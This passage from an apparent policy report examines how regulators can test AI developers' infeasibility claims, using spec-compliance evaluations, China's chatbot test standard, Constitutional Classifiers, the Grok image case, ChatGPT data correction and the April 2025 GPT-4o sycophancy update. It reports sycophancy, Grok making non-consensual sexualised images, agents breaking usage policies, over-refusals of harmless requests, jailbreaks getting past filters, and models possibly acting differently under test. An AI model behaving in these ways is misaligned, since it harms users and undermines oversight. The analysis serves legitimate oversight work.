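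### Documents that contradict themselves

A behaviour specification can also be impossible to follow by accident, because two rules that are each sensible may leave no acceptable answer in some situation. The developer can often remove this kind of impossibility by rewriting a sentence, unlike the kind that follows from the fairness identity.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched OpenAI's Model Spec for conflicting rules. They divided the document into 405 rules. Higher-ranked rules override lower-ranked ones, so they compared only rules of the same rank. They grouped these by topic and used a language model to look for concrete situations in which two rules could not both be followed. The model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand.

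In one of the five conflicts, a user submits code that contains an error and asks the model to add comments and return only the code. One rule prohibits changes the user didn't request, and another requires code meant to run to have no syntax errors, so the model can't obey both. A different conflict concerned sycophantic reassurance, which is close to the main subject of the Attorneys General's letter. OpenAI's team responded positively and began discussing the findings.

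The search cost about $11 for each conflict the researchers confirmed, so an attorney general's office could easily afford a search. The office would still need someone to weed out false alarms, since eight of the thirteen reported conflicts were false. The researchers confirmed only five conflicts among 405 rules. A developer that blamed contradictory rules for its chatbot's flattery should be able to name the two rules that conflict.

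Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for contradictions indirectly, by finding questions on which models disagree. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote user requests that set each pair of values against each other, including versions in which the user already leaned strongly one way. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, which they cut to about 300,000 by removing near-duplicates.

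Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (it strongly favours it) and scored the twelve answers on it. The standard deviation of the scores measured how much the models disagreed. In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most models did.

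The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged by majority vote whether each answer complied.

| Scenarios (1,000 sampled from each group) | All five models passed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five models broke a rule in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that when five models give very different answers and every one breaks a rule, the rules may be flawed. For example, they found that an instruction to assume the user has good intentions can conflict with safety restrictions when a request might come from either a researcher or a criminal. All the scenarios, including the random ones, were built around conflicts between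 values, so these figures don't show how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary conversations.

Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models is weak evidence of a faulty document. Models may differ because of their training or abilities, and a real contradiction stays hidden if every model resolves it the same way. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers saw a conflict with rules that tell the model to present any point of view and treat no topic as off limits. Someone who thinks the medical evidence settles the matter might say that the models were right and the rules too broad. Whether to change the document or the models is partly a moral judgement, so an ethics board could help decide.

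The same study also found that some rules are too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges passed every answer. An overseer who cares about this difference has to ask for a stricter rule, because the developer could truthfully report full compliance with the existing one.

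### How often models follow the rules

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, asked whether a developer's model satisfies the developer's own document when the developer's own model is the judge. They thought this was the least that anyone should expect. They tested 16 models from six developers against three documents:

| Document | Statements | Test prompts | Compliance of the developer's model, judged by itself |
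|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 constitution | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google DeepMind's 2022 rules for its Sparrow chatbot | 23 | 460 | 64% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each statement, and the researchers chose a mixture that would draw out both good and bad answers. The percentages therefore reflect performance on fairly hard prompts. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google's models, so Google's low score may also be misleading.

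An overseer can learn more from the results for individual statements than from the averages. OpenAI says in its document that refusals should usually be a single sentence without preaching. Its models did well on this, while Claude models often failed because they explained themselves at length. A developer that wants brief refusals can evidently train a model to give them.

Almost every model did badly on a rule about preventing imminent harm because of how the rule was worded. It requires the model to acknowledge its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, the judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the explanation might have saved someone's life. An official who saw only the score would have concluded that the models ignored people in danger.

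Results have improved since 2025. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own test of 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn that the prompts are mostly simple and that the scores aren't weighted by importance, so a poorly written haiku counts as much as bad advice in a crisis. Anthropic also tests adherence to its constitution and reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high.

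Outside researchers found a similar trend. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used an automated auditor to provoke violations and checked each one against the relevant document. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's constitution, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's Model Spec. These results are evidence against any general claim that values are too vague for a developer to train into a model.

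Several of these tests include GPT-4o, and its results show how much a failure rate depends on the definition of failure. The last two rows come from Rhodes and Singer (2026, *BMMS*), who tested each rule with four prompts, ranging from a plain request to one that put the model under pressure.

| Test of GPT-4o against the Model Spec | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | A violation confirmed after an attempt to provoke one | 11.7% |
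| Guo and Wolfe | A score of 5 or lower out of 7 | 28% |
| Rhodes and Singer, by prompt | A violation of a rule worded as a strict duty | 36.2% |
| Rhodes and Singer, by rule | At least one violation of such a rule in four prompts | 70.7% |

A developer could truthfully quote the first figure and an attorney general the last. Rhodes and Singer left out rules that they could test only by requesting prohibited material. Models tend to obey those rules best, so the figures probably exaggerate the problem. An overseer who sets a maximum failure rate also needs to specify the prompts and define what counts as a failure.

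Rhodes and Singer also found that about 68% of the rules in the OpenAI and Anthropic documents could be tested on a single reply or action by a model, compared with about 25% of the rules in three sets of financial conduct regulations. Regulators mostly write duties for companies, such as a duty to design a system in a certain way. These percentages are rough, because a human expert disagreed with the researchers' method on a third of the sampled financial rules it had classed as testable. But the pattern matches the December 2025 letter, in which only three of the sixteen demands were about how a model should behave.

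### When a model is the judge

Nearly all of these studies use language models as judges, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. The judges often disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of 5,000 answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fault with about 36%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Their overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

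The researchers read the disputed cases and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. In one case, a user asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. The two models grading the answer disagreed, as two human officials easily could. o3 passed it because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it as unreliable because it left out two well-established theories.

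Comparisons between models depend less on the choice of judge than the scores do. When Rhodes and Singer replaced their judge with models from two other companies, one model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. They found little sign that their Anthropic judge favoured Anthropic's models. An overseer can therefore use such tests to find out which chatbot follows a rule best, but she should be wary of a law that requires, say, 95% compliance without naming the judge.

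Errors by the judge matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a chatbot really breaks a rule in 2% of its answers. The judge catches 90% of these violations but wrongly objects to 5% of good answers. The reported violation rate will be

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. An overseer can correct this if people first grade a sample of the same answers and measure the judge's two error rates:

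true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. It requires a few hundred answers and some readers who agree on what the rule means, but no access to the model.

### China's pass marks

China has already turned a broad demand about values into numbers. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets security requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. Formally it is a recommendation, but it guides the assessments that companies carry out before they register a chatbot for public use. It lists 31 risks in five groups, which range from violating "core socialist values" to discrimination and infringing people's rights. Each company has to build three sets of test questions:

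| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions drawn for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should not refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

Reuel and colleagues had found that available methods could not make a model follow "mainstream values" all the time. The standard avoids that problem by allowing one unacceptable answer in ten. A company also can't pass by having its chatbot refuse everything sensitive, because the third bank includes questions it should answer on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and religion. An American state that disliked all of these values could still copy the design, for example by testing whether a chatbot refuses to encourage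 self-harm but will talk to a teenager about sadness.

The weakness is that the company writes the questions and can run the test itself. Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers 89% of the time, just below the pass mark. On a random draw of 1,000 questions, it will pass by luck about one time in six. If the company can make five draws and submit the best, the chance of a pass rises to about 60%. The company could also train the chatbot on the question bank. An overseer can prevent most of this by keeping some questions secret and drawing the sample herself, though she would need someone to write the secret questions.

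The standard also shows that a value can be easy to test and still objectionable. Chinese officials can specify answers about politics because they are willing to decide which answers are correct. Officials elsewhere may find neutrality hard to specify partly because they are unwilling to decide this, or because their constitutions bar them from doing so.

### The price of one narrow prohibition

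Developers have better evidence for narrow prohibitions than for any other behavioural demand. In January 2025 Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which described filters meant to stop a model from helping people make chemical and other weapons. The developers listed permitted and forbidden subjects and used language models to generate thousands of examples of each. They then trained one filter to check the user's input and another to check the reply as the model produces it.

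In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model, the filter cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of real conversations, it made the model refuse 0.38 percentage points more often, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. Running the filter took 23.7% more computing. In early 2026 Anthropic described a new version that used about a fortieth of the computing of a comparable earlier filter and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

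The filters gave good but imperfect protection. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four participants got through all eight stages within about a week. The filters also blocked legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus, which used them, refused to give a user a study plan for synthetic biology. An extra refusal rate of 0.38 percentage points is an average across all users, and the rate could be far higher among biology students.

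These figures don't show that a filter against flattery would have equally small drawbacks. Chemists can list dangerous substances and procedures in advance, but the same praise may be kind to one user and harmful to another. Anthropic also measured its own product. Still, the study gives officials a useful standard for what a developer can report: how often the harm occurred before and after the safeguard was added, how many more harmless requests the model refused, and how much more computing the safeguard used. A developer that says a safeguard would ruin its chatbot should have such figures or be willing to collect them.

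### What would settle the question

The most useful missing evidence would come from testing one named behaviour on every major chatbot under the same conditions. For example, an independent body could write several thousand conversations in which a user describes a delusion, including some that run to hundreds of messages. It would keep them secret, have people check the grading, and publish how often each chatbot confirmed the delusion. It would also count cold or needlessly suspicious replies to users who weren't deluded. Six months later, it would repeat the test with new conversations.

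Developers' claims that they cannot lower a failure rate further would be more credible if developers using different methods all levelled off at about the same rate, despite documented, serious effort. If one reached 1% while the others stayed at 20%, the others would have to explain why they couldn't do the same. Large gaps already exist. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that AI agents took actions forbidden by their own makers' usage policies at rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3.

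A single low score would be much weaker evidence because, as Chan notes, it may reflect a behaviour that is hard to instil and not a lack of effort. He also warns that developers who have to publish their scores might make their specifications vaguer or leave out the rules they expect to break. An overseer should therefore keep old versions of a specification and ask why a rule was removed. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do this because the code of practice asks signatories to submit their specifications.

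Stanovsky and colleagues object that test results don't carry over to untested situations. A developer could check this by recording its model's test score before release and then having people grade a random sample of real conversations, with the users' identities removed. If models with better test scores also behave better in use, officials can rely on pass marks for the behaviours checked this way. If they don't, perhaps because some models behave differently when they detect a test, officials could learn little from a pass mark about what users experience. Chan wants developers to publish regular results from real use. OpenAI's estimate of political bias in ChatGPT's answers is an early example, but outsiders can't check it without access to the conversations.

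## Telling inability from unwillingness

A test can show how often a chatbot confirms delusions, but not why its developer hasn't reduced the rate. An official who isn't an engineer usually has to decide whose explanation to believe. The developer's engineers may say that nobody could do better, while an outside researcher says that they hardly tried.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another if she has no opinion of her own to rely on. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. All five are weaker when most of the experts work for developers.

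### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice usually can't check the premises of a technical argument, but she can watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because a coached witness can have both. An official could ask the outside researcher for a numbered list of objections and make the developer answer each one in writing. The developer still has an advantage, since it can cite internal experiments that the researcher hasn't seen. An answer that relies on such experiments should count only if the developer includes the results.

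Agreement among experts matters less than it seems to. Goldman showed why with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Let H be the claim that a demand is infeasible, and suppose two experts, X and Y, both assert it:

new odds of H = old odds × P(X says H | H) / P(X says H | not H) × P(Y says H | X says H, H) / P(Y says H | X says H, not H)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer calls a demand infeasible 90% of the time when it is and 30% of the time when it isn't. An official who began by thinking the demand 50% likely to be infeasible should move to 75% after hearing one such engineer, and to 90% after a second who worked it out separately. But if the second engineer is just as likely to repeat the first's opinion when it is false as when it is true, the repetition adds no evidence and the official should stay at 75%, even if a hundred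 more engineers do the same. Colleagues who have all read the same internal report come close to this, so an official should ask how each of them reached the conclusion, and give more weight to two engineers who ran separate experiments than to twenty who heard about one.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them. In AI the most impressive credential is having trained a large model. Few people outside developers get to train one, so the best-qualified witnesses tend to be those with the most to lose.

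An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies, though companies may also choose to fund studies of the drugs they expect to do well. He advises novices to prefer the unbiased expert if only one of two is biased. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do if all the experts may be biased, as is usual in AI. Developers want fewer duties, companies that sell filters want more, and some academics depend on developers for money or access. An official can still give extra weight to people who testify against their own interest, as Ruckelshaus did with the catalyst makers. She can also compare what a company tells her with what it tells its customers,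 since a company that advertises precise control over its chatbot's personality cannot easily claim to a regulator that it lacks that control.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Most people today can't check a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Claims that something is infeasible can become checkable in the same way. If a developer says in January that nobody can estimate a user's age from a conversation, and a rival launches a system that does so in June, an official can see without any training that the developer was wrong. American carmakers earned a bad record of this kind in 1964. AI companies are younger, and apparently nobody keeps a list of their claims. An overseer could start one by recording each claim, its date and the layer of the system it concerns, then checking it again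 a year later.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a recent critique of Goldman's approach, distinguishes two ways to choose between experts: judging the question oneself and judging the people who testify. It accepts that a novice has little hope of succeeding at the first. An official, however, can also look at what companies do. Three recent cases show how much she can learn from that.

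### Grok's sexualised images

At the peak in early January 2026, people were using Grok thousands of times an hour to undress others in photographs without their consent, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Grok posted the results publicly on X, a social network with the same owner. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied in time. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

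X announced new restrictions two days later. According to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), the company said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. This applied to everyone, including paying users. X also said it would stop people from generating such images from scratch, but only where they are illegal.

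The restrictions came nine days after Ofcom's first contact, so they can't have required a scientific discovery. The limits by country are more informative. If X can block an image in one country, it could at least try the same block in others, and where it doesn't, it has chosen not to. That choice may be defensible, since a company can have good reasons not to apply one country's law worldwide, and Ofcom itself pointed out that British law doesn't require this.

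An announcement doesn't show that a restriction works. After X's statement, nine journalists tried to get sexualised images out of Grok. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that they still could, even when they warned that the people pictured did not consent. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, including 31 where the journalists had told it that the person was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. Five days later it complied with 29 of 43. That is a fall from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

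Taken alone, these failures could mean that the company tried hard and found the problem difficult, or that it did little. But when the same journalists gave identical prompts to systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta, those systems refused. This makes the first explanation much less plausible, at least for prompts this blunt. The refusals don't show that the rival systems would resist a determined abuser, and those systems may also refuse harmless requests, such as one from a swimwear shop preparing its catalogue.

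An official also has to check which product a promise covers. X's statement was about the Grok account and Grok inside X, but Grok is also available as a separate app. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by that app. The Online Safety Act generally covers an image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet only if the image is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service. Yet after talks with Ofcom, the company had restricted the app too, which the regulator apparently had no power to order.

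In mid-October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now determine whether X had complied with the law. It had not yet issued a provisional decision. While gathering evidence, it found that accounts with no proof of age could still see some pornography that X was supposed to hide from them, and X fixed this. The company had also stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images in the separate Grok app, and had barred companion chatbots such as "Ani" from sexually explicit conversations with British users. People who disguise their location can probably get round these limits, but the limits show that Grok's makers have some means of restricting it.

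### Correcting personal data in ChatGPT

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have false information about them corrected. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and in April it set conditions for lifting the ban. According to the Garante's publication *ChatGPT*, OpenAI had to let people correct false statements the chatbot made about them, or erase the data if correction was technically unfeasible. The Garante had therefore accepted technical infeasibility as a reason not to correct data before OpenAI needed to give one. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure and said that correction was technically impossible "as of now", Security Affairs reported.

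ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. His organisation, noyb, filed a complaint in April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and Schrems confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date, saying this wasn't possible. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would also block all other information about him, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024).

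The second complaint concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. By the time he complained in March 2025, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to search the web when asked about a person, and it no longer told the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objected that the false information might still be in the model.

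OpenAI's claim was roughly right about the model. A chatbot has no date-of-birth field that an engineer can overwrite. Its answers come from billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and it may have guessed Schrems's birthday without ever having stored one. "Impossible" was too strong, though, because researchers can change single facts in a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits often fail to carry over to related facts, so the edited model may still say the tower is in France. Nobody has shown that a company could make such edits reliably for millions of people.

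The claim was wrong about the product. OpenAI could have told ChatGPT not to give birthdays without a source, and the web search stopped the murder story without correcting the model. The name filter also worked, though crudely. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. These included Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board, and "David Mayer", a name that many people share and that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

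Whether a fix to the product is enough is partly a legal question. Holmen's neighbours see only what ChatGPT writes, but noyb argues that the GDPR also covers false data that a company keeps but doesn't show. An engineer who can explain what the model contains may not be able to say whether that reading of the law is right.

European regulators have discussed this at length but decided very little. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT, whose report rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the rules (EDPB, 2024). This follows from the GDPR's principle that a company must be able to show that it complies. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* says the taskforce noted that OpenAI steered people towards erasure when correction wasn't feasible. The taskforce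 also found that OpenAI's warnings about mistakes were helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024).

The Austrian authority passed Schrems's complaint to the Irish one because OpenAI's European headquarters is in Dublin. It was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Ireland also took over Holmen's complaint, which noyb listed as pending around the start of 2026. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ruling rested almost entirely on a procedural point about jurisdiction, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine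 and it wasn't even close*, so it did not address the technical claim.

A smaller case produced a better answer from OpenAI. Someone in the Netherlands had asked for a copy of all the personal data that the company used for training. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) sets out the reply. OpenAI said its training data had no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found no trace of this person's, but it couldn't find every passage that mentioned them. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The regulator closed the case when the person didn't write back, without ruling on whether OpenAI could have done more. Still, this reply is far more useful to an official than "we can't correct data", because it separates what the company can search for from what it can't. The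 official could ask, for example, why it can't search for a full name together with a home town.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's best-known failure over flattery in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Within days users were posting examples of the chatbot praising absurd business plans and encouraging people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the worst of it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

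Before the release, the model did well on automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and passed the safety checks. The small share of users who had been given the update also seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who try out a model by talking to it, said it felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide whether a model was ready measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The managers weighed the good results against the testers' vague unease and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

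It also identified a probable cause. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The attorneys general singled out these clicks in their letter eight months later.

Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI was unable to prevent the release. It could have waited or measured sycophancy first. Researchers at Anthropic had published suitable tests in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and had found sycophancy in all five assistants they tried, including OpenAI's.

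The speed of the withdrawal does not show that sycophancy can be removed quickly. OpenAI needed only four days because it could return to an older model, and doing so removed only the flattery that the update had added. Reducing sycophancy further took months and a new model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o had given sycophantic replies to 14.5% of prompts designed to elicit them, and GPT-5 to fewer than 6%. Many users then complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

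### Five questions for an official

The three cases suggest five questions that an official can ask without any engineering knowledge. The public record answers only some of them.

| Question | Grok's images | Personal data in ChatGPT | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do rivals do it? | Yes, three refused the same prompts | No rival is known to correct facts reliably inside its model | All five assistants in the 2023 study flattered users |
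| Did the company ever measure it? | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not before release |
| Who worked on it, and for how long? | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Researchers studied related problems, but the numbers aren't public |
| Does it do this in some countries or for some customers? | Yes, where such images are illegal | People in Europe can opt out of having their data used in training, which is not the same as correction | No sign of it |
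| What partial fix does it offer? | Limits by country and for non-paying users | A filter on names, erasure requests, web search | A new system prompt, then the old version |

**Do rivals do it?** Comparing a developer with its rivals is most useful when they all face the same test, as they did with the Grok prompts. The comparison can mislead an official if the rival succeeds by refusing nearly everything, or has fifty times as many engineers as the small company she is assessing. If no rival does it, that is weaker evidence of inability than it seems. They may all rely on the same training method and share its limits, or they may share a reason not to try, since every chatbot company gains when people keep coming back. Proof that it can be done may come from outside suppliers, as it did with exhaust controls, so an official should also ask universities and companies that sell safety tools.

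A developer that says it can't reduce flattery any further should be able to state how often its chatbot flatters people now. If it has never measured this, it doesn't know whether its efforts failed. But sometimes nobody has a good measure, and a company under pressure to produce a number may count whatever is easiest. Officials can also do harm by punishing a company for its answer. The most damaging public evidence about the GPT-4o update came from OpenAI, and a company that expects to be sued for being so candid will publish less next time.

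An official can ask how many people worked on the problem, when, and what they tried. She should ask for the same figures for another project, because she can't judge whether three engineers for a month is a small effort without a comparison. She might learn that sixty spent the year making the chatbot more engaging. Figures like these were the most telling evidence against Chrysler. But a company can easily inflate them by assigning people to a project it doesn't want to succeed. A small effort can also be honest, because some limits take only a few people to establish, such as the conflict between the three fairness demands on sentencing software.

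**Does it do this in some countries or for some customers?** A company that already restricts its chatbot in Britain can no longer argue that it doesn't know how to. It may still be right not to do the same elsewhere. Chatbots in China avoid many political subjects, and their makers could presumably make them do so everywhere, but few people outside China would call it unwillingness if they didn't. Business customers may accept a stricter filter because their staff use the chatbot for a narrow task, while the same filter could spoil it for a novelist. A company may also announce a restriction that doesn't work well anywhere, as the journalists found with Grok.

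Most developers that say they can't fix a problem will admit that they can partly fix it, and an official can then ask why they don't do that much. She may mistake a crude fix for a good one, so she should ask what it breaks and how much of the harm remains. Blocking a name, for example, stops a chatbot from discussing anyone who shares it, and Meta's stricter rules for teenagers also cut off questions about menstruation. She should not treat every partial fix as proof that a complete one was possible, because companies would soon stop offering any.

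The answers count for less if they all come from the same source. Suppose a developer states in one letter that its rivals can't do it either, that it has measured the problem, and that twenty people worked on it for a year. The official then has one piece of testimony, much as she would from Goldman's engineers who repeat each other. The rivals' behaviour is usually the best place to start because she can check it without the developer's help.

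### Yardstick competition and collusion

The economist Andrei Shleifer turned comparison between companies into a method of regulation in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). He imagined a regulator in charge of several similar companies, each with a monopoly in its own area. As in Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator can see only what each company spends. Shleifer's solution was to set each company's price at the average cost of all the others:

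price for company *i* = (sum of the other companies' costs) / (*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of companies. Because its own cost isn't in the formula, a company can't raise its price by being wasteful, and it keeps whatever it saves. If the companies are identical and the regulator treats their spending on improvements in the same way, each of them will choose the efficient amount of effort. Shleifer's main example was Medicare, the American health programme for older people. It had recently begun to pay hospitals a fixed sum for each diagnosis, whatever the individual hospital had spent.

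A state could apply the idea to chatbots by comparing failure rates instead of costs. Suppose it runs the same thousand conversations about delusions on four chatbots:

| Developer | Delusions confirmed per 1,000 conversations | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 above |
| B | 12 | 19.3 | 7.3 below |
| C | 10 | 20 | 10 below |
| D | 8 | 20.7 | 12.7 below |

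Suppose developer A has more failures than developer B. If the state fines developers for each failure above the others' average, only A pays, and the state doesn't have to decide how hard the problem is. But a fine alone would give B no reason to improve, because A's poor result raises the average B is compared with. The state would also have to reward developers that do better than average, for example with lighter inspections.

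The method assumes the companies face the same task, but the makers of a companion app may serve lonelier people than Google does. Shleifer suggested adjusting for differences the regulator can observe. Using the same test conversations for every company removes some of these differences. He also thought the regulator had to ignore companies' complaints and be prepared to let an inefficient one go bankrupt. The threat of bankruptcy is hard to make credible, as Ruckelshaus found with Chrysler.

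Collusion defeats the method. If all four developers agree to stay at 40, the average for each is 40 and nobody pays anything. An official who asks whether rivals do better will hear, truthfully, that they don't. Each developer has a reason to break the agreement, because cutting its rate to 10 would earn it the reward and leave the other three 10 above their new average of 30. But with so few companies, the others would notice quickly and could retaliate. The developers may not even need an agreement, since each can see that no other is cutting its rate.

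European carmakers did something close to this. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche had met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and assured one another that none of them would clean the exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined all of them except Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, a total of €875 million. A regulator who had compared the five companies' tanks could easily have concluded that larger ones were impractical.

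The Commission accepted some of what the carmakers had discussed, such as standardising the opening through which drivers fill the tank. The largest AI developers also meet to discuss safety, through the Frontier Model Forum, and officials should want them to share filters and tests. Officials should worry when developers agree among themselves how much protection is enough, or when several of them call the same demand infeasible in nearly the same words. Rewarding the first company to prove the others wrong would make such an agreement harder to keep, as would comparing the developers with companies outside the group, such as a university spin-off that would lose nothing by contradicting them.

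### How to find out whether the questions work

Nobody seems to have tested whether officials who ask questions like these judge infeasibility claims better than officials who don't. Researchers could test this with old claims whose outcomes are now known, from industries such as cars, chemicals and telecoms as well as AI. They would collect forty claims, including twenty where what the company called infeasible turned out to have been achievable at the time, and remove the names. Officials without technical training would then judge the claims using only information that was public when the company made them. Some would get the answers to the five questions, and others just the company's statement. An official who guessed would have less than a 1% chance of getting 28 or more right, so a score that high would suggest real ability. A third group, made up of engineers, would judge the same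 claims to show how much the officials missed.

The result would depend on how the researchers chose the claims. People remember the carmakers who wrongly said "impossible" more than the companies that were right, so a sample of famous cases would reward officials for being suspicious of everyone. The researchers should report separately how often officials excused a company that could have complied and how often they blamed one that couldn't. If the questions reduced only the first kind of error, they might just be making officials more suspicious.

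Lawsuits could provide a better answer for AI. The states suing OpenAI may obtain records of what its engineers tried, when, and what their managers told them, much as New Mexico obtained the messages about parental controls at Meta. Before those records become public, someone could write down what the outward signs suggest about each claim, with a level of confidence. If these predictions are mostly right, attorneys general could rely on the five questions to decide which companies to pursue. If they are often wrong, because serious work left no trace outside the company or an apparently sincere effort was a sham, officials will have to examine internal records before they accuse anyone of being unwilling.

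## How much skill and access a check takes

An overseer can check some infeasibility claims from outside, by comparing a chatbot with its rivals or counting its bad replies. To check others, she needs access to the inside of the model or to the company's records of what its engineers tried. The skill her team needs also depends on the claim.

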